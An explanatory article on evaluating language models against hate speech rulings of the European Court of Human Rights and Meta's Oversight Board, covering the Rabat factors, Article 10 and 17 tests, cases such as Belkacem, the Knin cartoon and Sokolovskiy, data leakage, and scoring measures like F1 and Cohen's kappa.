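# Testing language models against court and oversight-body rulings on hate speech and incitement

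## What courts and oversight bodies decide about hate speech and incitement

Researchers have begun to test language models on hate speech and incitement cases that a court or an oversight body has already decided. They tell the model what someone said or posted, in what setting, and what the authorities or the platform did about it. The model gives an outcome, such as whether a right was violated or whether a post should stay up, and sometimes its reasons. The researchers then compare its answer with the published ruling. The rulings come from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg and the Oversight Board, which reviews what Meta does with posts on Facebook and Instagram. In other tests, lawyers or trained annotators classify posts under a national criminal statute, such as section 130 of the German Criminal Code, and researchers compare the model's answers with their classifications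 instead of a ruling.

### The Covenant and the Rabat factors

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, protects freedom of expression. Under its third paragraph, a state may restrict that freedom only if the restriction is provided for by law, serves an interest that the article recognises (the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals), and is necessary for that purpose. Necessity includes proportionality, which means that a restriction must go no further than its aim justifies. Article 20(2) requires states to prohibit by law any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". A good deal of hateful speech falls short of that threshold, and a state may restrict it under Article 19 but does not have to.

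A ban that a state passes to comply with Article 20 still restricts expression, so it must also meet the conditions of Article 19(3). The Covenant does not define hatred or incitement. In 2011 the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) held workshops on which expression states should prohibit, and in October 2012 experts meeting in Morocco adopted the Rabat Plan of Action, which OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013) includes as an appendix. The experts had found little case law, and had found that states left serious incitement unprosecuted while using vague laws against minorities. For definitions, the plan refers to principles from ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation. Under these, advocacy requires an intention to promote hatred publicly, and incitement means statements that create an imminent risk of discrimination,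 hostility or violence against members of the targeted group.

The Rabat Plan of Action sorts troubling speech into three levels: speech that is a crime, speech that is not a crime but may justify a civil suit or an administrative sanction, and speech that calls for no sanction but still raises concern about tolerance and respect. Its six factors distinguish criminal speech from the rest. Two overviews of case law from the European Court of Human Rights, *Article 10 Hate speech* (2024) and the *Guide on Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), provide facts that illustrate each factor, though the Court decided those cases under its own tests.

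Context means the social and political situation in which the speech appeared. In *Leroy v France* (2008), a cartoonist had drawn the attack on the World Trade Center with a caption approving of it. The Court took into account that the drawing came out two days after the attack and in a politically sensitive region. The speaker's standing with the audience also matters. In *Lenis v Greece* (2023), the speaker was a senior official of the Orthodox Church, to which most Greeks belong, and the Court noted how many people he could influence.

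The plan requires intent, so negligence, recklessness and merely passing material on do not suffice. In *Jersild v Denmark* (1994), the Court held that only particularly strong reasons could justify punishing a journalist for airing someone else's remarks in an interview. The content and form factor covers how provocative and direct the speech was, and its style. Satire is not automatically protected. In *M'Bala M'Bala v France* (2015), the Court found that a blatant display of hatred under the guise of an artistic production could be as dangerous as an open attack. But vulgar language may be only a matter of style, as the Court accepted in *Savva Terentyev v Russia* (2018).

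Extent is how far the speech reached, such as whether it was a single leaflet or a national broadcast, and whether it went to a closed circle or the open internet. The television company in *Roj TV A/S v Denmark* (2018) had broadcast support for terrorist activity to a wide audience. The last factor is the likelihood of harm, including how imminent it was. Incitement is an inchoate crime, which means that the offence is complete even if nobody acts on the words. A court applying the Rabat test must still find a reasonable probability that the speech would have stirred up action against the group, through a fairly direct causal link. The defendant in *Romanov v Ukraine* (2020), who with others had distributed 1,500 copies of a call for armed revolt, argued that the copies could not have harmed the state. A court applying the Rabat test would have to weigh that argument, but the European Court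 gave it no weight because it decided the case under Article 17 instead, as described below.

It is not entirely clear how the six factors combine. A one-page summary from Faith4Rights (2022), a project on religion and human rights, states that a statement must fulfil all six parts to amount to a criminal offence. The 2012 text does not state this requirement. It proposes a six-part threshold test and explains the parts, several of which, including context and extent, are matters of degree. Bodies that do not have to decide whether anyone committed a crime use the factors more loosely, as guidance.

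### The Article 10 test

The European Convention on Human Rights binds the member states of the Council of Europe, and the Strasbourg Court hears complaints that a state has broken it. In a hate speech case, the applicant is typically someone who has been convicted or ordered to pay damages by national courts and has used up the remedies available there. Article 10 guarantees freedom of expression in its first paragraph and permits restrictions in its second. The Court asks four questions in order, and the state must satisfy it on the last three to avoid a finding of violation.

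The European Court of Human Rights first asks whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression, and usually finds that it did. According to the Court's *Guide on Article 10 of the Convention* (2025), interference includes a criminal conviction (even with a suspended sentence), an order to pay symbolic damages, the confiscation of a publication, the loss of a broadcasting licence and the dismissal of a civil servant on political grounds. But the Court has found no interference where a prosecution ended fairly quickly in discharge or acquittal and did not deter the applicants from publishing.

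The Court next considers whether the restriction was lawful. The statute, as the national courts interpret it, must be precise enough for people to know what it forbids, because a vague speech offence makes selective prosecution more likely. Turkey lost on this point in *Altuğ Taner Akçam v Turkey* (2011). The applicant, a history professor, faced accusations of "denigrating Turkishness" over an editorial about the Armenian population, and the Court held that the offence was too broad and vague to count as law in the required sense. A state can therefore lose a case without the Court deciding whether the words were hateful.

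The restriction must also pursue a legitimate aim listed in Article 10(2). In hate speech cases, governments most often invoke the rights of others, national security, public order and safety, or the prevention of crime. Few cases are decided on this requirement. According to the European Court of Human Rights, however, a state cannot rely on national security or public order to keep views from the public when those views do not incite violence.

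Most cases are decided on the final question, whether the restriction was necessary in a democratic society, meaning that it answered a pressing social need and was proportionate to its aim. The Court starts by favouring the speaker, and has held since *Handyside v the United Kingdom* (1976) that Article 10 also covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". However, Article 10 does not normally protect speech that promotes or justifies violence, hatred or intolerance. The Court considers whether the statement was made against a tense political or social background, whether a fair reading in context makes it a direct or indirect call for violence or a justification of hatred, and how the speaker made it and what harm it could lead to. In *Perinçek v Switzerland* (2015) the Court explained that the outcome depends more on how these factors interact than on any one of them. Much of this overlaps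 with the Rabat factors, but those help to decide whether a speaker committed a crime, whereas the Court uses its factors to help decide whether a state went too far.

The penalty must also be proportionate. *Ifandiev v Bulgaria* (2019) concerned a writer whose book, according to the government, preached antisemitism. A Bulgarian court had ordered him to pay damages for two untrue statements in it about a trade-union leader, one of them that the man was a Freemason. The Strasbourg judges considered only those two statements, not the book as a whole, and found a breach of Article 10 because the damages were manifestly disproportionate.

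When deciding whether a restriction is necessary, the Court gives national authorities some room, called the margin of appreciation, to judge how much restriction their society needs. The Council of Europe's *Freedom of Expression*, a handbook on Article 10, links this margin to differences in culture, history and legal system, and stresses that it comes with European supervision of both the legislation and the decisions applying it. The margin widens when remarks incite violence against a person, a public official or a section of the population, as the Court held in *Sürek v Turkey (no. 4)* (1999).

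The Court also leaves the definition of the offence of incitement to national law and national courts. It checks whether those courts relied on an acceptable assessment of the relevant facts and whether the resulting restriction was compatible with the Convention.

### Article 17 and *Belkacem v Belgium*

The Court rejects some complaints before reaching the four questions. It does so under Article 17 of the Convention, which provides that nothing in the Convention gives a state, group or person a right to do anything aimed at destroying the rights it protects. The drafters had in mind totalitarian movements that might use democratic freedoms to abolish democracy. When the Court applies Article 17 directly, the speaker cannot rely on Article 10, so the Court does not weigh the speaker's interest against the state's or consider whether the sentence was too heavy. Instead of finding no violation,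 it declares the application inadmissible as incompatible with the Convention. The speaker keeps other rights, such as the right to a fair trial.

Because applying Article 17 is a drastic step, the European Court of Human Rights reserves it for exceptional and extreme cases, where it is immediately clear that the applicant is using free expression against the Convention's values. The Court has identified several features of cases that met this threshold: a general and vehement attack on a whole group, radical aims or measures, and repeated or systematic displays. The cartoonist's message in *Leroy*, which glorified the violent destruction of American imperialism, did not meet it. The Court held that the message did not amount to a denial of fundamental rights and could not be equated with racist, antisemitic or Islamophobic remarks. It then examined the conviction under Article 10 and found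 no violation.

Once the threshold is met, a small audience may not help the speaker. In *Norwood v the United Kingdom* (2004), the applicant displayed a poster attacking all Muslims in the country and argued that there was no evidence that any Muslim in his rural area had seen it. In *Witzsch v Germany (no. 2)* (2005), the applicant wrote a private letter denying Hitler's responsibility for the Holocaust. Both applicants lost under Article 17. A court applying the Rabat factors would have had to count the limited reach in their favour.

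The Court can also use Article 17 less drastically, as an aid in interpreting Article 10. *Zemmour v France* (2022) concerned generalised negative statements about Muslim immigrants. The case did not meet the threshold for applying Article 17 directly, but the Court used the article to help decide how wide a margin of appreciation France had and whether the speech deserved enhanced protection.

*Belkacem v Belgium* (2017) concerned Fouad Belkacem, the leader and spokesman of an organisation named Sharia4Belgium. In a series of YouTube videos, he called on viewers to overpower non-Muslims, teach them a lesson and fight them, and he advocated jihad and Sharia. Belgian prosecutors charged him under a 2007 anti-discrimination law. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *European Court of Human Rights finds hate speech not protected*, the court of first instance inferred that he had intended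 to incite from his aggressive tone and because he kept uploading videos after receiving a summons. An appeal court reduced his sentence from two years in prison to a suspended term of eighteen months, with a fine of 550 euros.

Belkacem told the Strasbourg Court that he had only wanted to spread his ideas and opinions and had never meant to incite anyone. Seven judges unanimously rejected his application. The European Court of Human Rights' *Hate speech by the leader of a radical Salafist organisation* (2017) reports that they had no doubt the videos were markedly hateful, and that they agreed with the Belgian courts that he had sought to stir up hatred, discrimination and violence towards all non-Muslims. They found such an attack incompatible with tolerance, social peace and non-discrimination. They also said that defending Sharia while calling for violence to establish it could count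 as hate speech, which is a narrower position than press accounts of the case might suggest. Voorhoof (2017), in *European Court of Human Rights*, notes that they repeated the rule about exceptional and extreme cases and found that this was one. Because Belkacem could not rely on Article 10, they did not need to decide whether his suspended eighteen-month sentence was proportionate.

### The Oversight Board and the Knin cartoon

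The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions to leave up or remove particular posts. One of its early hate speech rulings, *Knin cartoon* (June 2022), describes both the procedure and the dispute. A user who has reported a post that Meta then leaves up can appeal to the Board. The Board sends Meta a shortlist, Meta confirms that the cases are legally eligible, and the Board then picks cases for full review. Meta sometimes reverses its decision during this process. A panel of five members prepares the ruling, drawing on submissions from the users and Meta, public comments and commissioned research, and a majority of the whole Board must approve it. The ruling upholds or overturns Meta's decision and binds the company. The Board may add policy recommendations, which Meta must answer but need not follow.

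The Board judges each post first against Meta's Community Standards and stated values, of which Meta calls "Voice" paramount, and then against human rights standards. The Covenant binds states, not companies, but Meta has committed itself to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary framework. The Board therefore uses the test in Article 19(3) to assess Meta's rules and their application. It asks whether the rule was clear, whether it served a legitimate aim, and whether removing the post was necessary and proportionate.

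In December 2021, a Croatian page with over 50,000 followers shared the post in the Knin case, a re-edited version of Disney's Pied Piper cartoon lasting two minutes and ten seconds. In the video, rats overrun a city and harass its people. A piper plays his magic flute, the rats follow him into a tractor and disappear, and everyone lives happily ever after. A viewer who knows nothing of Croatia would see a children's story and not understand why it includes a tractor.

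But the city in the video is Knin, which was the capital of a breakaway Serb entity during the war of the 1990s. Croatian forces retook it in 1995 in Operation Storm, which reportedly led to the displacement, execution and disappearance of ethnic Serb civilians. Some Serbs fled on tractors, and people have since used references to tractors to humiliate and threaten Serbs. The piper comes from Čavoglave, a village known for an anti-Serb song about that war. The rats sing about a Serbian resistance leader of the Second World War. Read with this history, the video compares ethnic Serbs to vermin and celebrates their expulsion, and comments under the post showed that viewers understood it this way.

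Users reported the video 397 times, and about 40 reviews by Croatian-speaking moderators found nothing wrong with it. The moderators understood the language, but Meta had instructed them to apply the letter of the policy and not to evaluate intent. The Board concluded that they had taken the rule to require an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. Context therefore affected the outcome only once the case reached people with the authority to consider it. When the Board took the case up for full review, Meta found that the post broke the spirit of its hate speech policy and removed it. Later, while drafting its explanation for the Board, Meta concluded that the post had broken the letter of the policy as well.

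The Board overturned the original decision to leave the post up. It found two attacks in the video under Meta's rules, the comparison with rats and the support for expelling Serbs. It also found a veiled threat that violated a separate policy on violence and incitement. Meta had argued that expulsion without violence is not a violent threat, but the Board answered that forcing people out is itself an act of violence.

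Under human rights standards, the Board first criticised the policy's wording, since 40 mistaken reviews suggested that it was unclear. It nevertheless found removal necessary and proportionate, because a label or warning screen would not have protected people against the cumulative effect of such content. It used the Rabat factors as a guide and concentrated on context, intent, content and form, and extent. The video had drawn over 380,000 views on a page known for anti-Serb sentiment. The Board did not believe that the post would lead to imminent harm, and it acknowledged that Article 20(2), as interpreted in the Rabat plan, requires imminent harm to justify a restriction. It still considered removal justified because, in its view, a company may apply less strict standards when it removes content than a state must meet when it imposes criminal or civil penalties.

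### Whether a state may punish, and whether a company should publish

The last step in the Knin ruling shows how the two bodies differ. The European Court decides whether a state was entitled to restrict someone's speech in the way it did, while the Oversight Board decides whether Meta should carry a post. A national criminal court, like a lawyer who labels posts under the statute that court applies, decides whether the speech meets the definition of an offence.

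These questions can have different answers for the same words without anyone having made a mistake. The Board ordered the Knin cartoon off Facebook but accepted that it posed no imminent danger, so its ruling does not justify prosecuting the people who made it. When the European Court finds no violation, as in *Leroy*, it holds that the national authorities stayed within their margin of appreciation. Another state could have chosen not to punish the cartoonist, and the Court's judgments on similar speech are not always consistent. A finding of a violation does not mean that the speech was harmless, as the cases of the professor's vague statute and the Bulgarian author's damages show.

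Some complaints come from the targets of the speech rather than the speaker. In *Budinova and Chaprazov v Bulgaria* (2021), members of a targeted group complained, under the right to respect for private life, that the authorities had given them no redress against public statements stereotyping them. In such a case, a finding of violation means that the state did too little about the speech.

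## How a ruling is turned into a test case and scored

Researchers choose the rulings, extract the facts from each one, and remove the reasoning and result, which would give the model the answer. They decide which answers the model may give and record which one counts as correct, usually the one the court or oversight body reached. Then they put the question to the model and score its reply. Choices at each step can raise or lower the score even if the model is no better or worse at law.

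*Sokolovskiy v Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided on 4 June 2024, illustrates every step. Ruslan Sokolovskiy was a Russian blogger with about 470,000 YouTube subscribers. In one video he walked around a church in Yekaterinburg playing Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players catch cartoon creatures overlaid on their real surroundings. In 2017 a Russian court convicted him of inciting hatred and insulting religious beliefs, and gave him a suspended prison sentence of three and a half years. Voorhoof reports that the European Court unanimously held that the conviction had violated Article 10.

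### Choosing rulings that the model has not already read

Most complaints to the Strasbourg Court never lead to a judgment. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) reports that in 2015 the Court issued 891 judgments on the merits, while single judges declared inadmissible or struck out some 78,700 applications. Most rejected applications fail on formal grounds, such as a missed deadline, but some cases about extreme speech, such as *Belkacem v Belgium*, also end with a decision on admissibility. A test built only from Article 10 judgments therefore leaves out some of the most extreme speech and some of the clearest wins for the state.

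A test case can also be contaminated, meaning that the case or its ruling is in the model's training data. The model can then give the right answer from memory. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) reports early experiments in which models had memorised Strasbourg cases, especially popular ones.

Sokolovskiy's case is a likely candidate for memorisation. Human Rights Watch described the church video and called the criminal sanctions groundless in *Russia* (2017), published the day after the conviction. Voorhoof analysed the judgment on Strasbourg Observers in August 2024, and Inforrm (2024) republished the analysis two days later. In September, Law & Religion UK summarised the judgment by paragraph number in *Balancing free speech and religious sensitivities*. Any model whose training data run past that summer may have been trained on several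 accounts of the outcome. Changing the names would hardly help, because a prosecution over catching Pokémon in a church is unusual enough to identify the case.

One remedy is to use only rulings published after the model's training cut-off, the date at which its training data end. This leaves few cases to choose from, and newer models may have cut-offs later than those rulings. Raina and colleagues collected 30 Article 10 cases published from April 2025 onwards, but the model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, has a cut-off of 31 August 2025. They estimated that roughly half of the cases could fall inside the training window, though they expected little memorisation of such recent and little-discussed judgments. A case may also have been discussed publicly long before the ruling. Training data ending in 2023 could not include Strasbourg's decision on Sokolovskiy's complaint, but could include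 a prominent human rights organisation's view that the conviction was unjustified.

Researchers can instead keep the older rulings and test an older model. A model with a cut-off before June 2024 cannot have been trained on the Sokolovskiy judgment. However, the result then applies to a model that people may no longer use. Raina and colleagues call this trade-off circular, because the well-known older cases are safe to use only with models that are no longer state of the art.

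The most secure remedy for leakage is to ask about pending cases and wait for the rulings, since a ruling that does not yet exist cannot leak. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, presented a website that did this for the Strasbourg Court, displaying its forecasts beside the eventual decisions. But the wait can be long. The Court's registry (its administrative staff) published a summary of Sokolovskiy's complaint in February 2020, more than four years before the judgment. The Court may also merge or split applications in the meantime, so a forecast no longer corresponds to a single ruling.

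### Extracting the facts and removing the reasoning

Strasbourg judgments suit this kind of test because they follow a standard order. The Court recounts the procedure and the facts, including the relevant national law, then summarises the parties' arguments, gives its assessment and states the result. The paragraph numbers that Law & Religion UK gives for *Sokolovskiy* show where a researcher could cut that judgment.

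| Part of the judgment | What it contains | What the researcher does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, paragraphs 5 to 61 | The videos, the Russian trial and appeal, the sentence | Shows it to the model |
| Parties' arguments, 79 to 88 | Sokolovskiy's case and the government's reply | Shows or withholds it, depending on the test |
| Necessity assessment, 103 to 113 | Why the Court found the Russian courts' reasons inadequate | Withholds it |
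| Finding, 114 | Violation of Article 10 | Withholds it and records it as the reference answer |

The model's input would therefore describe a popular blogger who commented on religion, often crudely, and who filmed himself in the church, criticised the head of the Russian Orthodox Church and questioned the existence of Jesus and the Prophet Muhammad. It would also describe how the Russian courts reached their verdict. The investigator had commissioned a team of experts to report on the videos. Believers had testified that the videos offended them, while other witnesses, some of them Christians, had seen only sharp criticism in language suited to a young audience. The facts section ends in May 2019, when a court in Saint Petersburg stopped the enforcement of the sentence because Russia had partly decriminalised the conduct.

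The researcher would withhold the Court's answers to the four Article 10 questions and its refusal to apply Article 17, which it declined to do because it found the comments were not virulent enough. The Court accepted that the conviction had a legal basis and a legitimate aim, but found against Russia on necessity. The Russian courts had relied on two prosecution witnesses, one absent and the other anonymous, and had simply endorsed the expert report. They had taken short phrases out of context and had not asked whether the videos contributed to a debate of general interest. The appeal court had acknowledged that the videos contained no calls for illegal or violent acts, and the Strasbourg judges held that a speculative danger does not amount to a pressing social need. The judges also did not consider the suspended sentence moderate, given how strongly such a penalty can deter others.

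Most of these grounds concern how the Russian courts handled the case. If a researcher reduced the facts to a description of the videos, much of what decided the case would be missing, and a model that answered "no violation" would have lacked the relevant information.

It is harder to decide whether a test case should include the parties' arguments. The Russian government claimed that one video had legitimised violence against Muslims and their deportation. The registry's 2020 summary describes the same video as touching on teenage suicide, the ritual slaughter of sheep and an internet blackout in Iraq during a state examination. Leaving out the arguments may remove the government's most serious allegation from the test case, but including them gives the model some of the legal analysis, so the test measures less of the model's own.

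### Four possible inputs

The facts section of the final judgment is the most complete of the available inputs. It covers both sides and describes the events as the Court understood them when it ruled. However, the Court wrote it in the same document as the ruling that serves as the test's answer.

The registry of the European Court of Human Rights writes its summary before the ruling, when the Court "communicates" a case to the government by sending it a statement of facts with questions to answer. This happens with about 15 to 20 per cent of applications, according to *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, by Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues. The ruling therefore cannot have shaped the statement in *Sokolovskiy v. Russia* (2020), but the statement gives the facts as the applicant submitted them, and its wording favours him. According to the statement, the trial court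 "unreservedly endorsed" the experts' findings, the appeal court rejected his appeal "in a summary fashion", and the believers who testified for the prosecution could not name any of the videos under cross-examination.

The questions at the end of the statement reveal more about the eventual ruling. The registry asked whether the Russian courts had considered the context, whether they had assessed the expert evidence for themselves, and whether the videos contained any calls to violence. Four years later, the Court answered all three questions against Russia. A researcher who uses such a statement should delete the questions, because they would give the model an outline of the Court's reasoning.

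An oversight body's case summary has the same weakness as the facts section of a judgment, because the body writes it after deciding the case. For example, the Oversight Board's account of the Knin cartoon explains the video's allusions, so a model that reads the account doesn't have to work out that the video is about Serbs. A test that uses the Board's summary can show whether a model draws the right conclusion from an explained post, but not whether it would have understood the post alone.

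The original post avoids that problem and is closest to what a moderator sees, but it is often hard to use. The Knin cartoon and the Sokolovskiy videos are recordings, and the Russian courts ordered Sokolovskiy's removed from the internet. Posts may also need translation, which can change their tone. In Human Rights Watch's version, Sokolovskiy said he regretted not catching "the rarest of Pokemons: Jesus". In the registry's version, he merely reported that he had not caught him and added that he was not surprised, since some people say Jesus does not exist. The post alone is also not enough for a Strasbourg case, because the Court reviews what the state did about the speech. The original post suits tests of whether a platform should remove content or whether the content meets the definition of a crime.

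### How a court's own facts can give away its ruling

Leakage occurs when the wording of a test question, or its selection of facts, gives away the ruling. The simplest kind is a sentence from the court's reasoning that the researcher failed to remove. Leakage can also be subtler, because judges describe the facts that matter to their decision and leave out others. For example, a court that is going to find that national judges ignored the defence has reason to describe the defence in detail, and a reader can guess the result from the length of that description without any legal analysis.

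In work on an earlier generation of systems, Aletras and colleagues took 584 judgments under Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment), Article 6 (fair trial) and Article 8 (private life), with equal numbers of violations and non-violations for each article. They trained a support vector machine, a program that learns how strongly each feature of a text points to one outcome or the other. The features were frequent words and phrases of up to four words, and clusters of these that represented topics. They trained the program on nine tenths of the cases, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every case had been used for testing. The best combination of features had an average accuracy of 79 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

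The Court's description of the events was the most informative section, scoring 76 per cent on its own. Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond more to the facts of a case than to legal rules. They acknowledged that the Court writes this description and might tailor it to the outcome it prefers. They doubted the effect was large, because the Court mostly adopts facts that national courts have already established, it has to appear neutral, and the parties rarely dispute what happened. They would have preferred to use the original applications but had no access to them.

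Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues later reported a more basic fault in the study by Aletras and colleagues. The input text still contained some of the Court's own arguments, with references to the outcome, which made the program's performance look better than it was. They also proposed a distinction that the field had blurred, using *classifying* for identifying the outcome from a finished judgment and *forecasting* only for predicting it from documents written before the decision.

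To compare the two tasks, Medvedeva and colleagues used the same cases with two inputs, the facts in the final judgments and the registry's earlier summaries. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) report in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that the best program reached an F1 score of 0.92 with the final judgments and 0.64 with the summaries. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is explained in the last part of this section. They also reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found only 12 that used data suitable for that purpose.

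Leakage probably explains only part of the drop from 0.92 to 0.64. The earlier summaries give only the applicant's side, so the program also had less information. The size of the drop does not apply directly to language models that answer one case at a time, because the programs tested here learned from many pairs of facts and outcomes which phrases go with a violation. The language models have not been trained this way, although their training data may include many judgments.

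How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. A lawyer forecasting for a client needs a system that works before the judgment is written, and a high score on finished judgments is no evidence that a system can do this. Someone who wants to know whether a model applies Article 10 to established facts as the Court does has a better reason to use the Court's facts, since judges also apply the law to facts that someone has already settled. Leakage still weakens such a test, because the model may be responding to the selection of facts when it appears to be applying the law. The list of cited precedents can also leak material from the Court's reasoning. Raina and colleagues gave their model the precedents that the Court had cited in its assessment, and a model that knows those cases might infer the outcome from them.

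### Defining the answers and putting the question

For a Strasbourg case, the permitted answers are usually "violation" and "no violation" of a named article. In *Sokolovskiy*, the reference answer is "violation". Adding "inadmissible" as a third option would be sensible here, since the Russian government asked the Court to reject the complaint under Article 17. For an Oversight Board case, "leave up" and "remove" are clearer than "uphold" and "overturn", whose meaning depends on Meta's original decision.

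The question has to match what the body decided. The Court held that the Russian courts had not given relevant and sufficient reasons for convicting Sokolovskiy, so a test case should not ask whether his videos were hate speech and record "no" as the reference answer. In the commentary that Inforrm republished, Voorhoof points out that the judges also criticised the Russian courts for never examining whether the remarks were gratuitously offensive or incited disrespect or hatred towards the Church. Voorhoof argues that the Court might have accepted the conviction if the Russian courts had examined this and found good evidence of it. The judgment therefore supplies a reference answer only about this conviction, not about how another court should treat the same videos. Because the vote was unanimous, that answer is easier to determine than when judges divide.

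When writing the question, the researcher decides whether to name the article at issue and whether to explain the legal test. The instructions also have to require one of the permitted answers, because a response that doesn't reach a decision can't be scored. If the model can search the web, the researcher has to turn search off so that the model can't look up the ruling.

Some tests also require the model to give reasons. People or another language model can then compare these with the withheld paragraphs. For example, a model might answer "violation" in *Sokolovskiy* on the ground that playing a game in a church is harmless. That answer would match the outcome but leave out nearly everything the Court relied on.

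### Scoring the answers

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the reference answer. It means little unless the reader knows how often each outcome occurs. In an invented corpus of 100 cases, the Court found a violation in 80. Model A answers "violation" every time without reading the cases, so its accuracy is 0.80. This is the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common outcome. Model B reads the cases and correctly classifies 70 of the 80 violations and 10 of the 20 other cases, so its accuracy is also 0.80.

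Precision and recall help distinguish the two models. Precision is the share of a model's "violation" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of actual violations that the model identifies. Model B answers "violation" 80 times and is correct 70 times, so its precision is 70/80, or 0.875. It identifies 70 of the 80 actual violations, so its recall is also 0.875. Model A has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1. For "no violation", Model B scores 0.50 on both measures. Model A never gives that answer, so its recall is 0 and its precision is undefined.

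F1 combines precision and recall into one number, equal to twice their product divided by their sum. For "violation", Model A's F1 is 0.89 and Model B's is 0.875, so Model A scores slightly higher even though it doesn't read the cases. Averaging the F1 for both outcomes puts Model B ahead, at 0.69 to Model A's 0.44, if Model A's F1 for "no violation" counts as 0.

Cohen's kappa deals with the problem by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. The formula is

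kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the model's share of "violation" answers times the share of violations in the rulings, plus the same product for "no violation". Model A always answers "violation", so its chance agreement is 1 × 0.80 + 0 × 0.20 = 0.80. That equals its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0. Model B answers "violation" in 80 of 100 cases, so its chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68. Its kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

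| Measure | Model A: always "violation" | Model B: 70 of 80 and 10 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision for "violation" | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| Recall for "violation" | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| Recall for "no violation" | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.375 |

The invented proportions are close to the real ones. In *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions*, O'Sullivan and Beel (2019) tested trained classifiers on Strasbourg judgments under 12 articles, with violations as frequent in the test set as they had been in the past. The classifiers reached an accuracy of 68.83 per cent, while always guessing the historically more common outcome for each article reached 86.68 per cent. Among their Article 10 test cases, 45 of 59 were violations, which gives a baseline of 0.76, close to Raina and colleagues' 0.77. High precision is just as easy to achieve on such data. Of O'Sullivan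 and Beel's 595 fair-trial cases, 539 were violations, so tossing a coin for each case would give an expected precision of about 0.91.

The 79 per cent accuracy that Aletras and colleagues reported came from a set with equal numbers of each outcome. Chance agreement on such a set is always 0.50, so an accuracy of 0.79 corresponds to a kappa of 0.58. This is well above Model B's kappa of 0.375, even though Model B's accuracy is slightly higher. However, the leaked passages inflated the 79 per cent.

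Kappa can also mislead when one answer is very rare. Suppose two people each check 100 model replies for a required step, and each marks it missing in two replies, with no overlap. They agree on 96 of the 100, but chance agreement is 0.9608, so kappa falls just below 0. Similarly, the three law students who rated replies for Raina and colleagues agreed 97 per cent of the time on whether a step was present, but a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.14 because the steps were almost always there.

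None of these measures makes up for a small number of cases. If a model gets 80 out of 100 cases right, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 0.71 to 0.87. Raina and colleagues scored only 22 distinct cases. If a model gets 17 of 22 right, the interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.90, and one case changes accuracy by about four and a half percentage points.

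## Tests against Meta's Oversight Board decisions

The main test of language models against Oversight Board rulings is a pilot study by Nicolas Suzor and Lucinda Nelson of Queensland University of Technology, *GPT4 v the Oversight Board* (2024). They reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 could approximate the Board's decisions and explanations in almost all of its hate speech cases when given Meta's hate speech policy and a generic prompt. On their project website, they put the result at 13 of the 15 hate speech decisions released up to late 2023. The score is high, but they refined their prompts on the same decisions, and fifteen cases are too few to measure accuracy precisely.

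### Why they chose the Board's cases

Platforms have mostly automated moderation with classifiers, programs that learn from large sets of human decisions. According to Suzor and Nelson, companies have judged these programs by how consistently they match human reviewers, and have ended up with systems that do well on average but much worse on borderline posts. Many classifiers react to strong wording, so they flag reclaimed slurs and counterspeech (speech that answers or condemns hatred) and miss hatred expressed politely or in code. Suzor and Nelson wanted prompts that could distinguish hate speech from counterspeech, reclaimed language, and posts that may do harm but break no rule.

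The Board's hate speech rulings include many posts of this kind, and the Board publishes unusually detailed reasons, so a researcher can compare a model's explanation with them. The Board takes very few cases. The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) counts 398,597 appeals and 53 decisions in 2023, or about one decision for every 7,500 appeals.

A case that is hard for Meta's moderators may not be hard for a careful reader. The Oversight Board's *Violence against women* (2023) concerned two Instagram posts by a user in Sweden, both of which Meta had removed as hate speech against men. In the first, a woman described a violent relationship, and the caption stated that "men murder, rape and abuse women mentally and physically". Two reviewers examined this post a total of seven times and found a violation each time. After the Board selected the case, Meta reread the caption in the context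 of the whole post and accepted that the removal was a mistake. Meta generally does not let its reviewers consider intent. A model that is allowed to consider intent has an easier task, so a good score in the pilot does not mean that the model moderates better than they do.

The second post was harder. In a video, a woman called herself a man-hater but said that she did not hate all men and that such hatred is rooted in fear of violence. She compared men who commit violence against women to venomous snakes. Meta maintained that she had expressed hatred of men. The Board, with some members disagreeing, read the video as condemning violence against women and ordered Meta to restore it.

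### The chain of prompts

Suzor and Nelson built a chain of prompts that breaks one difficult question into several smaller ones. They divided Meta's hate speech policy into single steps because it is long, and models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. They also asked the model to reason before answering, worked on automated checks for errors, and added important failed responses to the prompt as examples.

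For the second Swedish post, a researcher might ask a model a chain of questions: whether the speaker is talking about people with a protected characteristic (here, sex), then whether she expresses contempt for them, and then whether she is condemning violence. The Board and Meta agreed on the first answer but disagreed on the second. The separate answers would show at which step the model departs from the Board, which "remove" alone would not.

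### Preparing the facts

Suzor and Nelson did not have the original posts, so they worked from the descriptions in the Board's public summaries. Because they wanted a method that did not depend on a person to explain each post, they tried to give the model only what a viewer could have seen, including details such as the username. Where possible, they removed the Board's judgments about context, intent and meaning.

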